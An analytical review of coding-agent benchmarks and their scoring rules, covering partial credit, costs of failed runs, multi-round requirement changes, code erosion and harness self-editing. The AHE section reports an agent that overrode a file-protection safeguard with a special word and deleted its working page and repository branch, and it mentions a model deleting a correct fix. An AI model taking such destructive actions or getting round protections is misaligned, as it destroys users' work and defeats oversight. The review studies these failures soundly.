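On SWE-EVO, GPT-5 with SWE-agent resolved 10 of the 48 tasks (20.83%) and had a Fix Rate of 31.44%. The difference comes from the 38 unresolved tasks, on which its average Fix Rate was about 13%. We can't tell whether it fixed few tests on those tasks or fixed many and lost all credit by breaking one.

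Pham and colleagues also use the Fix Rate to separate models with the same resolve rate. In OpenHands, GPT-4.1 and the open model gpt-oss-120b each resolved one task, but their Fix Rates were 4.65% and 2.08%. They conclude that GPT-4.1 consistently repairs more tests. But with only 48 tasks, the gap equals about 1.2 tasks, so partial success on just two tasks could explain all of it.

### Credit for each stage

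An evaluation can also give partial credit for each stage of the work. Kuang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents*, did this for setting up a project so that its code runs. They planted errors, such as a wrong file path or an unsupported version of Python, in the installation instructions of 323 repositories. This produced 4,201 sets of instructions with 9,471 errors in total. The agent had to describe each error, suggest a fix and write a script that set up the project correctly.

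| Agent, with Claude 4 | Errors described correctly | Fixes suggested correctly | Project set up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repo2Run | 52.2% | 47.3% | 22.9% |
| OpenHands | 54.2% | 36.1% | 10.6% |
| SWE-agent | 52.4% | 34.5% | 9.4% |

The three agents described errors about equally well, but Repo2Run, which specializes in this kind of work, succeeded more than twice as often as the others. The difference arose after the diagnosis, which the success rate alone couldn't show.

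Kuang and colleagues conclude that agents struggle to turn a correct diagnosis into working commands. The drop from 47.3% to 22.9% is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the first figure is measured per error and the second per project. If a project has two errors and an agent has an independent 47.3% chance of fixing each, it fixes both 22.4% of the time, almost exactly Repo2Run's actual 22.9%. The same calculation gives OpenHands 13.0%, above its actual 10.6%, so OpenHands probably failed on some projects despite suggesting the right fixes. Many of the projects have only one planted error, which would raise the expected rates for both agents and leave more of the drop unexplained.

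The grades for the middle stages are also less certain. It is clear whether a script sets up the project, but a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged whether the descriptions and fixes matched the reference answers. *EvoConfig* (2026) later reused all 4,201 cases and the same stage-by-stage measures, again with older models (GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3).

### Whether part of a fix is worth anything

The Fix Rate and the simple step score weight all tests or steps equally, so a test that a program starts without crashing counts as much as a test that it calculates the right answer. An agent that passes the easy tests can get a respectable score without attempting the hard part of the task.

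Weights can reduce this problem. In July 2026, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, released 46 long tasks, such as repairing a climate-data program or reproducing a published experiment. Each task has K subtasks, and its score is a weighted average:

R = (w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K)

Here r is the score on a subtask, from 0 to 1, and w is its weight. The weights are equal by default, but the designers gave little weight to the simple checks that agents can see and most of the weight to harder hidden cases.

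The choice of weights can greatly change the score. Leaving aside the two tests it breaks, the patch that fixes six of 10 tests scores 6/22, or 27%, if those six are easy tests with a weight of 1 and the other four have a weight of 4. If the six are the important tests, with a weight of 4, and the other four have a weight of 1, it scores 24/28, or 86%. Someone has to decide which tests are important, and readers can check that decision only if the benchmark publishes its weights and the result for each subtask.

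The October version, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), has the same difficulty. It adds 30 tasks in which an agent sees six examples of a program's behavior and must write a program that behaves the same way on three hidden examples. The average score across all models is 0.221 with pass-or-fail scoring and 0.653 on a six-stage scale. Li and colleagues interpret the gap as progress that pass-or-fail scoring misses. Some of it surely is, but the size of the gap also depends on how much credit the scale gives for the lower stages, so a stricter scale would shrink the gap even if the programs were the same.

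Half a fix is useful mainly when the task can be split. A typical SWE-EVO task combines six pull requests, which are changes that developers proposed and reviewed separately. An agent that completes three of them may have given its user three working features. The Closure bug can't be split this way, because changing only two of the three files leaves the program inconsistent. I'd give partial credit on tasks that can be split and only a separate diagnostic score on those that can't.

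Partial work is also worth less if nobody knows which part is wrong. In 14 runs of the July experiments, agents stopped on their own with scores of at least 0.75 but below the 0.95 needed to pass. Seven of the models did this on the same legal task, which involves about 600 documents. They scored from 0.80 to 0.87 and had roughly 20 minutes left. A lawyer who received that work would have to check every answer to find the bad ones.

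Nashid and colleagues point out that a failed patch may still give a developer a useful start, and they call for a measure of how close it is to the ideal fix. A more direct test is to give some developers the failed patch and others the original code, then compare how long each group takes to finish. Without such a test, we can't say how many minutes of work a score of 60% saves.

Partial scores are useful for comparing models when nearly every run fails. In July, 50 of 782 runs passed, 90 scored between 0.75 and 0.95, and 241 scored below 0.05. Pass-or-fail scoring would count the last two groups alike as failures. The rankings by pass rate and by average score had a correlation of 0.74, so some models ranked differently depending on the measure.

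Newer models have made the pass rate more informative again. In October, GPT-6 Astra reached a score of 0.95 on 37 of 77 tasks (48.1%) and GPT-5.6 Sol on 32 (41.6%), while their average scores were almost the same, at 0.69 and 0.67.

The October version also scored runs every 30 minutes, which shows whether partial progress lasted. Of 693 runs with a score at 30 minutes, 267 gained more than 0.05 afterwards. Only 65 runs finished more than 0.05 below their score at 30 or 60 minutes. Most of these runs were on games or puzzles, where a later move can undo earlier work.

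### What failed runs cost

In the multi-hunk study, failed runs cost more than successful ones for all four agents at November 2025 prices. Gemini CLI's failed runs used 5.4 times as many input tokens as its successful ones.

| Agent | Cost of a successful run | Cost of a failed run | Total cost per repaired bug | Share spent on failed runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | $1.88 | $3.69 | $2.17 | 13% |
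| Codex | $0.17 | $0.30 | $0.22 | 20% |
| Gemini CLI | $0.37 | $2.02 | $3.05 | 88% |
| Qwen Code | $0.49 | $0.62 | $2.17 | 77% |

The total cost per repaired bug includes the failures that a user has to pay for along the way. If S is the cost of a successful run, F the cost of a failed one and p the success rate, then:

cost per repair = S + F × (1 − p) / p

Gemini CLI repaired 174 bugs and failed on 230. Each repair cost $0.37 for the successful run plus about $2.67 for failed runs, or about $3.04 in total. With failures included, its repairs cost more than Claude Code's, even though its successful runs were much cheaper.

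Some of these figures are unreliable. Codex doesn't log its token use, so Nashid and colleagues estimated it from the text of its prompts and responses. That method may miss text that Codex sent to the model repeatedly, which would make Codex look cheaper than it is. Qwen Code's token counts imply that a failed run cost about $0.71, not $0.62.

Counting only new input tokens would also be misleading. Claude Code stores earlier text and reuses it at a lower price, so its failed runs used 69.4% fewer new input tokens than its successful ones. But the failed runs read 110.5% more stored text and cost almost twice as much overall.

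Failed runs also took longer. Codex spent an average of 22 minutes on a failure and five on a success. Nashid and colleagues recommend that agents learn to recognize a hopeless attempt and stop. Their averages can't show how much this would save, because harder bugs can cause both failures and long runs. However, Gemini CLI's failed runs show some signs of unproductive work. Edits made up 42.9% of its actions in failed runs and 25.8% in successful ones, while running tests made up 17.5% and 23.2%, respectively.

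The gap is still large with newer models. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $664 on an unsolved task and $101 on a solved one. Between 83% and 99% of each model's spending went to tasks it never solved. The benchmark's rules partly explain this. If an agent declared a task finished but the result was wrong, the software made the agent continue. An agent therefore couldn't save money by giving up early, and most failed runs could continue until the three-hour limit.

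Across all models, the first hour accounted for 18% of the spending and 58% of the solved tasks, while the third accounted for 51% and 21%. A one-hour limit would therefore have saved 82% of the money and lost 42% of the solutions. Each task solved in the third hour cost $708, including the money spent on failures in that hour, compared with $90 in the first. Li and colleagues counted text that the agents sent repeatedly at full price, so the real difference is probably smaller. Even so, the third hour would be worthwhile only if a solved task is worth several hundred dollars to the user.

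## Sessions in which requirements change and the code persists

In most of the experiments so far, the goal stayed fixed while the agent revised its code, but real users often change the goal. They ask for a feature, try it, ask for another and sometimes reverse an earlier decision, and the agent has to make each change in code it wrote itself. In May, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 13 agents on such sessions in *EVOCODE-BENCH*. Their benchmark, usually written EvoCode-Bench, is unrelated to EvoCodeBench, the LeetCode benchmark of Zhang and colleagues.

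### Up to 15 requests in one workspace

EvoCode-Bench has 26 tasks of 5 to 15 rounds each, for a total of 227 rounds. In each round, the agent receives a new request within the same conversation and edits its files from the previous round. Hidden tests then check the new requirement and every earlier one that still applies. The agent passes the round only if every test passes.

A request can extend the program, correct something about it, or conflict with an earlier request. Schmid, in *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt*, describes a task in which the agent writes a tool that builds software from several parts. In round 1, if one part fails to build, the tool must carry on with the parts that don't depend on it. Round 5 reverses this rule, so the tool must stop starting new parts after a failure and mark the remaining ones as cancelled, unless the user chooses the old behavior. The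 tests for the old rule change, but the tests for the tool's other behavior still apply.

### MT@4 and SR

The main score, MT@4, gives each agent four separate attempts at a task. An attempt stops at the first failed round, and all later rounds count as failures. A round earns credit if any of the four attempts passes it. Since every attempt passes an unbroken run of rounds from the start, this comes to:

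MT@4 = average over tasks of (rounds passed by the longest-lasting attempt) / (rounds in the task)

If the four attempts at a ten-round task fail in rounds 3, 5, 5 and 8, the best attempt passed seven rounds, so the task scores 70%.

The other score, SR, tests each round on its own. The evaluator first applies the reference solutions for all earlier rounds, so the agent starts from correct code, and it gets one attempt:

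SR = (rounds solved from a correct starting state) / 227

The request and the tests are the same in both cases, but under MT@4 the agent works on its own earlier code instead of the reference code. If it can carry out a request in the reference code but not in its own, its earlier work presumably caused the failure. Shen and colleagues therefore use the gap between the scores to measure how much an agent's earlier code harms its later work.

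| Agent | SR (%) | MT@4 (%) | Tasks finished, of 26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7 | 54.0 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.4 | 52.4 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 44.0 | 9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 63.9 | 36.2 | 4 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 7.9 | 17.3 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.1 | 4.6 | 0 |

SR was 22 to 40 points higher than MT@4 for 12 of the 13 agents. MiMo was the exception. Shen and colleagues point to its many failures in round 1, but those would lower MT@4, not SR. Opus 4.6 ranked first on SR but third on MT@4. This change in rank rests on little data, since its lead over Opus 4.7 on SR is about five rounds out of 227, and its deficit on MT@4 is equivalent to 2.6 tasks out of 26.

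Averaged over all agents, the MT@4 pass rate fell from 46.7% in round 1 to 26.9% in round 3 and 21.3% in round 5. All 26 tasks have at least five rounds, so this drop doesn't come from a change in the set of tasks. SR stayed between 52% and 57% from round 3 to round 8, so the later requests weren't harder in themselves.

### How much of the gap is damage

Some of the gap would exist even if agents' earlier code never made later rounds harder, because MT@4 gives no credit after a failure and SR does. Suppose an agent has a 76.7% chance of passing any round, which is Opus 4.7's SR, and its own code is as easy to work on as the reference. On a nine-round task, which is about the average length, one attempt would score 33% on average. The best of four attempts would average 69% if they succeed and fail independently, or still 33% if they always fail in the same rounds. The actual MT@4 of 54.0%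 lies between these figures, so it is compatible with earlier code doing no damage to later rounds.

For Qwen3.5-397B, the same calculation gives 9% to 23%, well above its actual 4.6%. The first round is a likely cause of the gap. Round 1 requires agents to write a substantial program from scratch, and even with four attempts, they failed it on 53.3% of their tasks. Those tasks make up about two thirds of all the tasks they had failed by round 5. An agent that fails round 1 scores zero for the whole task on MT@4, but on SR it can still get credit for adding features to a program it couldn't have built itself.

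The falling curve has a similar problem, because under fail-stop scoring the pass rate on a fixed set of tasks can never rise. Among the combinations of agent and task that survived to each round, 78% got through round 2 in at least one attempt, 74% round 3, 85% round 4 and 93% round 5. Survivors tend to be strong agents on easy tasks, so these rates don't show that agents improve as they go. But they also give no sign that the agents' code becomes steadily harder to work on.

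As further evidence, Shen and colleagues report that agents starting from correct code solved 57.0% of the rounds they had failed in their own workspace, and that this share rises above 80% after round 12. However, most of these failed rounds must never have been attempted. The appendix lists 21,234 failed rounds but only 3,342 failed runs, and each run stopped at its first failure, so at least 84% of the failed rounds were scored zero without an attempt. In round 1, where agents did attempt every round they failed, they solved only 15.0% when given correct code. Round 1 has no earlier code, so in those cases another try was enough.

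A cleaner test would compare an agent's success in its own workspace with its SR on the same rounds, using only the rounds it reached in that workspace. The logs should allow this, though the longer conversation could still explain part of any difference.

Any damage such a test found would be something the tests in earlier rounds had missed, such as an untested fault or a design that makes the next change awkward. This is because an agent reaches round 6, for example, only if its code has passed all the tests for round 5.

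### Why agents failed a round

Shen and colleagues used a language model to label the failed rounds, then checked its labels. In 87% to 90% of the failed rounds, the agent hadn't implemented something the tests required. This is hard to reconcile with Schmid's conclusion that regressions are the real bottleneck. That conclusion draws on a figure for the strongest agents in round 2, where regressions made up 35% of only 17 failures.

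Reversals caused trouble in the first three rounds, when the pass rate was 43.2% for requests that added something, 31.9% for corrections and 25.0% for conflicts. From round 4 to round 6, the three pass rates were almost equal.

The average MT@4 was 50.1% on the only four tasks with a lasting specification file and about 21% on the others. Schmid also writes that agents that tracked the requirements in a document more than doubled their success, but the file was part of the task, not something the better agents did on their own.

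### Code that becomes harder to change

Tests can't measure an awkward design directly, so *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) scores the code itself as well as its behavior. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 checkpoints, each with a new specification. The agent gets that specification and its own earlier files, but not the earlier conversation or any tests. It can organize the program as it likes, because the tests only run it from outside.

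In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches source code. The first version handles only Python files. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third matches patterns in the code's structure, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the last adds three more languages. An agent that scatters rules for Python throughout the first version will have to rewrite much of it later.

Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

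verbosity = (lines that match a list of wasteful patterns or duplicate other lines) / (all lines)

The other measure, structural erosion, is based on cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and rises with every branch. Each function gets a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = (mass of functions with complexity above 10) / (mass of all functions)

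Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 16, and four functions of 25 lines, each with a complexity of 4. The large function has a mass of 16 × 10 = 160 and the small ones 4 × 5 = 20 each, so erosion is 160/240, or 0.67. If the agent splits the large function into four more small ones, erosion falls to zero.

By contrast, in a problem called forge, the main function Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints and its complexity rose from 13 to 92, which raised its mass from about 80 to 1,425. The first version read the command-line options with a standard library, while the last used its own code, with two nearly identical branches for each of seven options.

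Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average cost per checkpoint more than doubled from the first checkpoint to the last, and the share of checkpoints that passed the core-feature tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. SlopCodeBench has no equivalent of SR, so some of that fall may be because the later specifications are harder.

In an appendix, Orlanski and colleagues report that erosion has almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.018) and a weak one with its cost (0.167). Program length correlates more strongly with both, at −0.212 and 0.502. Erosion may still matter to people who have to read the code, but the study did not include human readers.

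### Older faults at later checkpoints

Agents in SlopCodeBench continue after a failure, so old faults can show up in later scores. The strict score requires a checkpoint to pass every test, including those from earlier checkpoints, while the isolated score excludes the earlier tests. GPT-5.5 did best on both, with 14.8% strict and 28.1% isolated, and no agent passed every checkpoint of any problem.

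GPT-5.5 met all the new requirements at 55 checkpoints but passed everything at only 29. At the other 26, nearly half, an older requirement was failing. This is more direct evidence of carried damage than the gap in EvoCode-Bench, because the agent attempted all of these checkpoints. It isn't a regression rate like the one Gao and colleagues measured within single problems, though, because the agent may never have met the older requirement.

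These models are no longer current. GPT-5.5 was still first on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard in October 2026, but the leaderboard listed no newer models.

### Comparison with human repositories

Orlanski and colleagues ran the same measures on 473 open-source Python repositories, sampling up to 30 points in each one's history.

| Measure | Agents | Human repositories |
| --- | --- | --- |
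| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Verbosity rose over the history | 75.5% | 68% |
| Erosion rose over the history | 77% | 53% |

Few repositories come near the agents' average, and only 18 of the 473 exceed it on verbosity. One of these is Hugging Face's transformers library, which repeats code because it implements each family of models separately.

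The list of wasteful patterns somewhat favors the humans, because Orlanski and colleagues drew it up partly from code that agents had written. The verbosity score also depends a good deal on the list. The paper reports 0.44 for the Opus 4.6 run, while Snorkel AI's leaderboard, which describes a longer list, reports 0.318.

The difference in how fast quality declined is less meaningful than the difference in how often it declined, because the steps aren't comparable. For an agent, a step is a whole new specification for a small program, and even late in a problem, the lines it changed amounted to almost 30% of the program on average. A step in a mature repository usually changes a much smaller fraction of the code, so any ratio will move more slowly. Verbosity increased nearly as often in the human code as in the agents' code.

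### Asking for cleaner code

The agents may have written poor code because the standard prompt instructed them only to satisfy the specification. Orlanski and colleagues tried two alternatives. One, called anti-slop, lists habits to avoid, such as huge functions, long chains of conditions and variables used only once. The other instructs agents to plan first and clean up at the end. The table compares the standard prompt with anti-slop, averaged over all checkpoints.

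| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Strict score | Cost per checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% | $0.66 → $0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% | $0.72 → $0.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% | $1.51 → $1.68 |

The agents started with much cleaner code, but it then got worse as usual, by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt ended with better code than it started with. The planning prompt had a smaller effect on quality and lowered the strict score for all three models.

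Orlanski and colleagues stress that prompting doesn't stop the decline. That is mostly true, but prompting does lower the starting point, which matters a lot over three to eight checkpoints. With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.5's average erosion was 0.21, below the human repositories' 0.34, and its verbosity was almost the same as theirs. The improvement may look larger than it is, because the prompt includes warnings against some of the things the two measures count.

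The prompt's effect on correctness is uncertain. With the prompt, GPT-5.5 passed about 11 fewer checkpoints, GPT-5.4 passed three fewer, and GPT-5.3 Codex passed the same number. Because there were only 36 problems, even the drop of 11 could be partly luck.

### Real project histories

The tasks in both benchmarks are invented. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), presented at ICML as *EvoClaw*, takes its tasks from seven open-source projects. *SWE-EVO* gives the agent a whole release in one specification, but *SWE-Milestone* gives it the work as a series of milestones, 98 in all, some of which depend on others. In one setting the agent builds on its own code throughout, and a failed milestone doesn't end the run. In the other, it starts each milestone from the developers' code.

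Scores were above 80% when agents started from the developers' code and at most 38.03% when they built on their own code. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1% between these settings. Agents attempt every milestone in both settings, so unattempted rounds can't explain this gap, although they can explain the one in EvoCode-Bench.

The conference page's plain-language summary calls these figures the share of tasks solved, which is wrong. They are averages of a partial score that combines recall (the share of required tests the agent fixed) with precision:

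precision = (tests fixed + 1) / (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)

The score is the harmonic mean of the two. An average milestone has about 17 tests to fix and 6,218 that should keep passing. An agent that fixes all 17 but breaks 1% of the rest, or 62 tests, has a precision of 18/80 and a score of 37%. A single bad import could break that many tests, as in the multi-hunk study.

In the continuous setting, agents kept implementing new features at a nearly steady rate, while precision levelled off. Deng and colleagues traced individual failing tests for Claude Opus 4.6 and found that later failures were increasingly inherited from earlier milestones. One unrepaired fault can therefore lower an agent's score repeatedly. At most 13.37% of milestones passed every test, and most of these came early.

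### Whether to stop at the first failure

If a user asks for a field called "checksum" and the program still writes the old name, the user will usually say so, and the agent will fix it in a minute. Under MT@4, this mistake ends the attempt. In a hypothetical ten-round task, one agent gets a field name wrong in round 2 but would have done everything else correctly. Another passes five rounds and then breaks the program beyond repair. The first scores 10% and the second 50%, though most users would prefer the first.

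Shen and colleagues justify the rule by arguing that results after a failure are hard to interpret. An agent that fails round 7 in a broken workspace may be bad at maintaining code, bad at repairing it, or unable to meet that round's requirements. They acknowledge that the rule may underestimate agents that can recover, and suggest testing recovery separately.

*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much recovery can matter. Its agents, which run on seven open models, build a web server and then change it in up to 100 further rounds. Without feedback, the best combination of model and software passed an average of only 6.2 rounds. When the agents saw the test results and could retry a failed round, they passed up to 12 times as many, and most of the gain came from the first three to five attempts per round. A fail-stop score without feedback would have missed nearly all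 of this ability to recover.

The test feedback in *StaminaBench* is better than most users' feedback. A user will notice a crash or a wrong label immediately, but may not discover for weeks that a report leaves out some records. SlopCodeBench and SWE-Milestone let the agent continue without telling it what failed. For faults that users are slow to notice, this is closer to real use than stopping the run or showing the agent the failed test.

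MT@4 is also lenient in that it counts the best of four attempts, while a user normally gets one. In round 3, at least one attempt was still passing on 26.9% of tasks, but all four were passing on only 7.7%.

A benchmark could record whether each round passes on the first try, then allow a few corrections and report how many the agent needed. The feedback to the agent should describe only what a user could see, such as a wrong total on the screen, and a separate set of hidden tests should decide the score. The first-try results would still show the round in which the code first went wrong, and the agent with the misspelt field name would need one correction instead of failing nine rounds.

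## Telling a better solution from a better agent

In EvoCode-Bench and SlopCodeBench, the code carries over from one request to the next, but the agent's tools, standing instructions and model stay the same. An agent can also modify itself and carry those changes forward. It might save a note on how a project runs its tests, write itself a search tool, or edit the software that decides when it may stop. A good change should improve the agent's later work, including work unrelated to the program it was writing when it made the change. Evaluators can't establish whether it does by scoring only that program, even if they score every version.

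### Four criteria

Zhou and colleagues, whose survey covers 108 methods, call a coding agent self-evolving only if it meets four criteria:

1. The change affects the agent itself, meaning its memory, skills, tools, context, control code or model. Repairing a patch or speeding up a program doesn't count.
2. The system generates the change from coding experience, such as test results or logs of earlier runs.
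3. The agent keeps the change and uses it in later work.
4. With the change, the agent solves more problems, or works more reliably or cheaply, than it did before under comparable conditions.

EvoCodeBench fails the first criterion because only the program changes between submissions. Zhou and colleagues therefore classify it as a test of solution-level adaptation. They put SWE-EVO in a separate category because a whole repository can advance by a release while the agent stays the same.

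The list makes the boundary look sharper than it is, because "later work" can mean later in the same task. The survey counts Reflexion as a memory method but excludes Self-Refine's loop for code, although both give a model written feedback on its last attempt and let it try again.

The looser sense of "self-evolving" is also the one many users care about more. Someone with one bug to fix wants to know whether the agent can use a failed test, and may not mind if it has forgotten everything by the next day. Confusion starts when people take evidence of better solutions as evidence of a better agent, or the reverse. On EvoCodeBench, for example, revision raised the number of accepted Python programs from 79 to 87. On another 100 problems of the same difficulty, that agent's first drafts would again solve about 79.

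The fourth criterion is the hardest to meet. Zhou and colleagues list results for 27 methods, but for 15 of them they give only a final score, without an earlier version's score for comparison (the original papers may include one). They also describe CTIM-Rover, which meets the first three criteria but apparently fails the fourth. It added memories from past tasks to an existing repair agent but did no better than the original agent, probably because irrelevant memories distracted the agent.

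### One cycle of harness editing

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) presents AHE, a system that edits an agent's harness, the software around the model. The paper tests AHE on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks such as setting up a web server. The starting harness had one tool, for running shell commands. AHE could edit seven kinds of component, including the system prompt, the tools, a long-term memory file and middleware (code that runs before or after the model's actions).

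Each cycle has five steps:

1. The coding agent attempts all 89 tasks twice with the current harness.
2. From the second cycle on, the software compares the results with those of the previous cycle, checks the predictions attached to each edit, and undoes edits that didn't work.
3. A second agent reads the logs and writes a report on why each task failed or succeeded.
4. A third agent reads the reports and edits the harness. For each edit, it records the evidence, the suspected cause, the tasks it expects to fix and the tasks it might break.
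5. The system saves each edit separately, so that it can undo one without losing the others.

The third agent is not allowed to change the model's settings or the grading software, and its instructions forbid task-specific solutions. All three agents ran on GPT-5.4.

One task shows how an edit to the agent's tools can prevent a failure. The agent had to set up a code repository and a web server that displayed a page from it. In round 7, it built a working server and checked it, but then deleted the page and emptied the main branch to leave "a clean repo for grading". The marking software got an error when it requested the page. An earlier edit had made the shell tool protect files after a successful final check, but the agent could override the protection with a special word, and it did. The next edit removed the override for finished work outside the temporary folder, with the prediction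 that this task and a similar one would now pass, and both did.

This is the same kind of loss as on Django issue 15277, where Qwen3-32B found the right fix and then deleted it. Here, though, the remedy is part of the agent and applies to every later task.

After ten cycles and about 32 hours, pass@1 had risen from 69.7% to 77.0%. With two attempts at each of 89 tasks, that is an increase from 124 successes to 137. OpenAI's own harness, Codex, scored 71.9%. The gain was 10 points on tasks of medium difficulty and 1.6 on hard ones.

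Lin and colleagues then added parts of the final harness to the original, each on its own. The memory file, which holds 12 lessons, raised the score by 5.6 points, the tools by 3.3 and the middleware by 2.2, while the new system prompt lowered it by 2.3. The three gains add up to 11.1 points, but the full harness raised the score by only 7.3. Lin and colleagues think that several parts made the agent repeat the same final checks, which wasted its limited time on long tasks.

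### How good the predictions were

Writing down a prediction before each test makes it harder to invent a reason for an edit afterwards. Lin and colleagues compared the predictions with the results over nine rounds, using precision (the share of predictions that came true) and recall (the share of actual changes that the agent had predicted).

| Prediction | Precision | Random guess | Recall | Random guess |
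| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks the edits would fix | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| Tasks the edits would break | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

The agent was much better at predicting what it would fix than what it would break. It predicted 43 regressions, five of which occurred, and failed to predict 40 others that did.

Lin and colleagues say the predictions of fixes are about five times better than chance, but their baseline is too easy to beat. The 45 regressions are 5.6% of the 801 results (89 tasks over nine rounds), which is exactly the random baseline for regressions. The baseline therefore seems to be a random guess among all 89 tasks, although an edit can fix only a task that was failing. About six tasks were fixed per round. If 30 tasks had failed at least once in the round before, a guess among those 30 would be right about 19% of the time. The agent's predictions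 are still more accurate than that, but by a factor of less than two.

Two attempts per task are also very few for judging an edit. Suppose a task succeeds half the time whatever the harness does. Its result will still improve from one round to the next 31% of the time, and an edit that was predicted to improve it will get the credit. Each round also includes several edits, so a correct prediction doesn't show which of them was responsible.

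### Testing the finished harness elsewhere

The 77.0% score comes from the same 89 tasks that were used to find failures, check the edits and pick the best of the ten rounds. Lin and colleagues therefore froze the harness and tested it in other settings.

The edits helped every other model tested. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 51.7% to 61.8%, Qwen-3.6-Plus from 56.2% to 62.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 36.5% to 41.6%. GPT-5.4 gained 2.3 points at both a lower and a higher reasoning setting. Lin and colleagues read this as evidence of general engineering experience. The gains are good evidence that the edits don't depend on one model, but all these runs used the same 89 tasks. Some of the gains could therefore come from lessons that fit particular tasks too closely, since those would help any model that attempts the same tasks.

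The new harness was then tested on new tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It resolved about as many issues as the original harness (75.6% compared with 75.2%, or two more out of 500) and used 12% fewer tokens, averaging 461,000 per issue instead of 526,000. Two other methods that had learned from Terminal-Bench 2 did slightly worse than the original harness on these issues and used more tokens.

### Tools that last for one task

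In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) let an agent change itself during a task. Live-SWE-agent, one of the three agents whose runs Kim and colleagues analyzed, starts with only a shell. It is invited to write its own tools as short scripts, and after each step it is asked whether a new tool would help. For one issue involving library catalogs in a binary format, it wrote a script that printed the records in readable form. It also writes more ordinary tools, such as an editor that warns when the text to be replaced isn't in the file. The standard shell command gives no such warning, so an agent can believe it has made an edit when it hasn't.

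With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified was 70.6% without these additions and 75.4% with them, and the average cost rose from $0.56 to $0.68 per issue. That is 24 more issues resolved for about $60 in extra spending, or $2.50 each.

The agent discards its tools after each issue, and Xia and colleagues leave the possibility of keeping them to future work. It still evolves by the survey's definition, because it uses a tool in later steps of the same task. But it is no better at the 500th issue than at the first. Its score therefore shows that an agent can usefully adapt to a task, but not that it accumulates anything from one task to the next. One advantage for evaluation is that there is no separate set of training tasks to overfit.

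It is less clear that the tools themselves produced the gain. On a sample of 50 issues, the plain agent resolved 62%. When the prompt invited it to write tools, but without reminders after each step, it wrote 2.92 tools per issue and resolved 64%. With the reminders, it wrote 3.28 and resolved 76%. The number of tools rose only slightly, while the resolve rate rose by 12 points, or six issues. The reminders may have led to better tools. But they also make the agent reflect on its work so far, which might help even without tools, and the experiment did not test reflection alone.

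Weaker models did worse with the invitation than without it. GPT-5-Nano's score fell from 44% to 14% on the same 50 issues because it often misunderstood the purpose of the tools and got stuck in a loop.

### The same budget without editing the harness

AHE attempted every task 20 times in the course of ten rounds. A model that simply tried each task many times would also solve more of them, so the fair comparison is with that model. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, made this comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which repairs 28 of the 89 tasks. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, and gave each method five attempts per task:

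- independent attempts with the original harness
- successive attempts with the original harness, each of which builds on the one before
- AHE, which edits one harness for all the tasks, with one attempt per task in each round
- a variant that edits a separate harness for each task

They ran everything twice, first without test results and then with the benchmark's own tests as feedback. The table gives the averages over the three models.

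| Method | Without test results: final answer correct | With test results: solved at least once in five attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Successive attempts | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One harness for all tasks (AHE) | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A harness for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

A single attempt with the original harness succeeded 68.2% of the time in the first set of runs and 67.6% in the second. Without test results, AHE therefore did slightly worse than no editing, and GPT-5.4 dropped from 75.3% to 69.7%. With test results, AHE's harnesses solved fewer tasks in five attempts than the original harness did.

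The right-hand column is an ever-passed rate, and a user could get those results only with access to the tests. The best harness's success rate in a single attempt is more relevant to someone who wants to reuse it. That rate was 69.7%, a gain of 2.1 points on the tasks used to develop the harness. Even this gain is within the noise, since the original harness with GPT-5.4 mini scored 59.4% in one set of runs and 56.9% in the other, a difference of 2.5 points.

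Wang and colleagues also split the benchmark into 45 tasks for editing the harness, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. On the 34 test tasks, the average score was 63.2% both before and after the editing. Opus gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 was unchanged and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. When the budget was doubled to ten attempts, Opus lost 0.3 points.

These results don't quite contradict those of Lin and colleagues. Wang and colleagues used a quarter as many attempts per task in their main experiment and half as many in the longer one. They also switched off a part of AHE that collects ideas from public coding agents, because it might import a harness already tuned to the benchmark. With 34 test tasks, a real gain of a few points would be easy to miss. Still, the two papers agree on the main point, since AHE's success rate hardly changed on new tasks in either.

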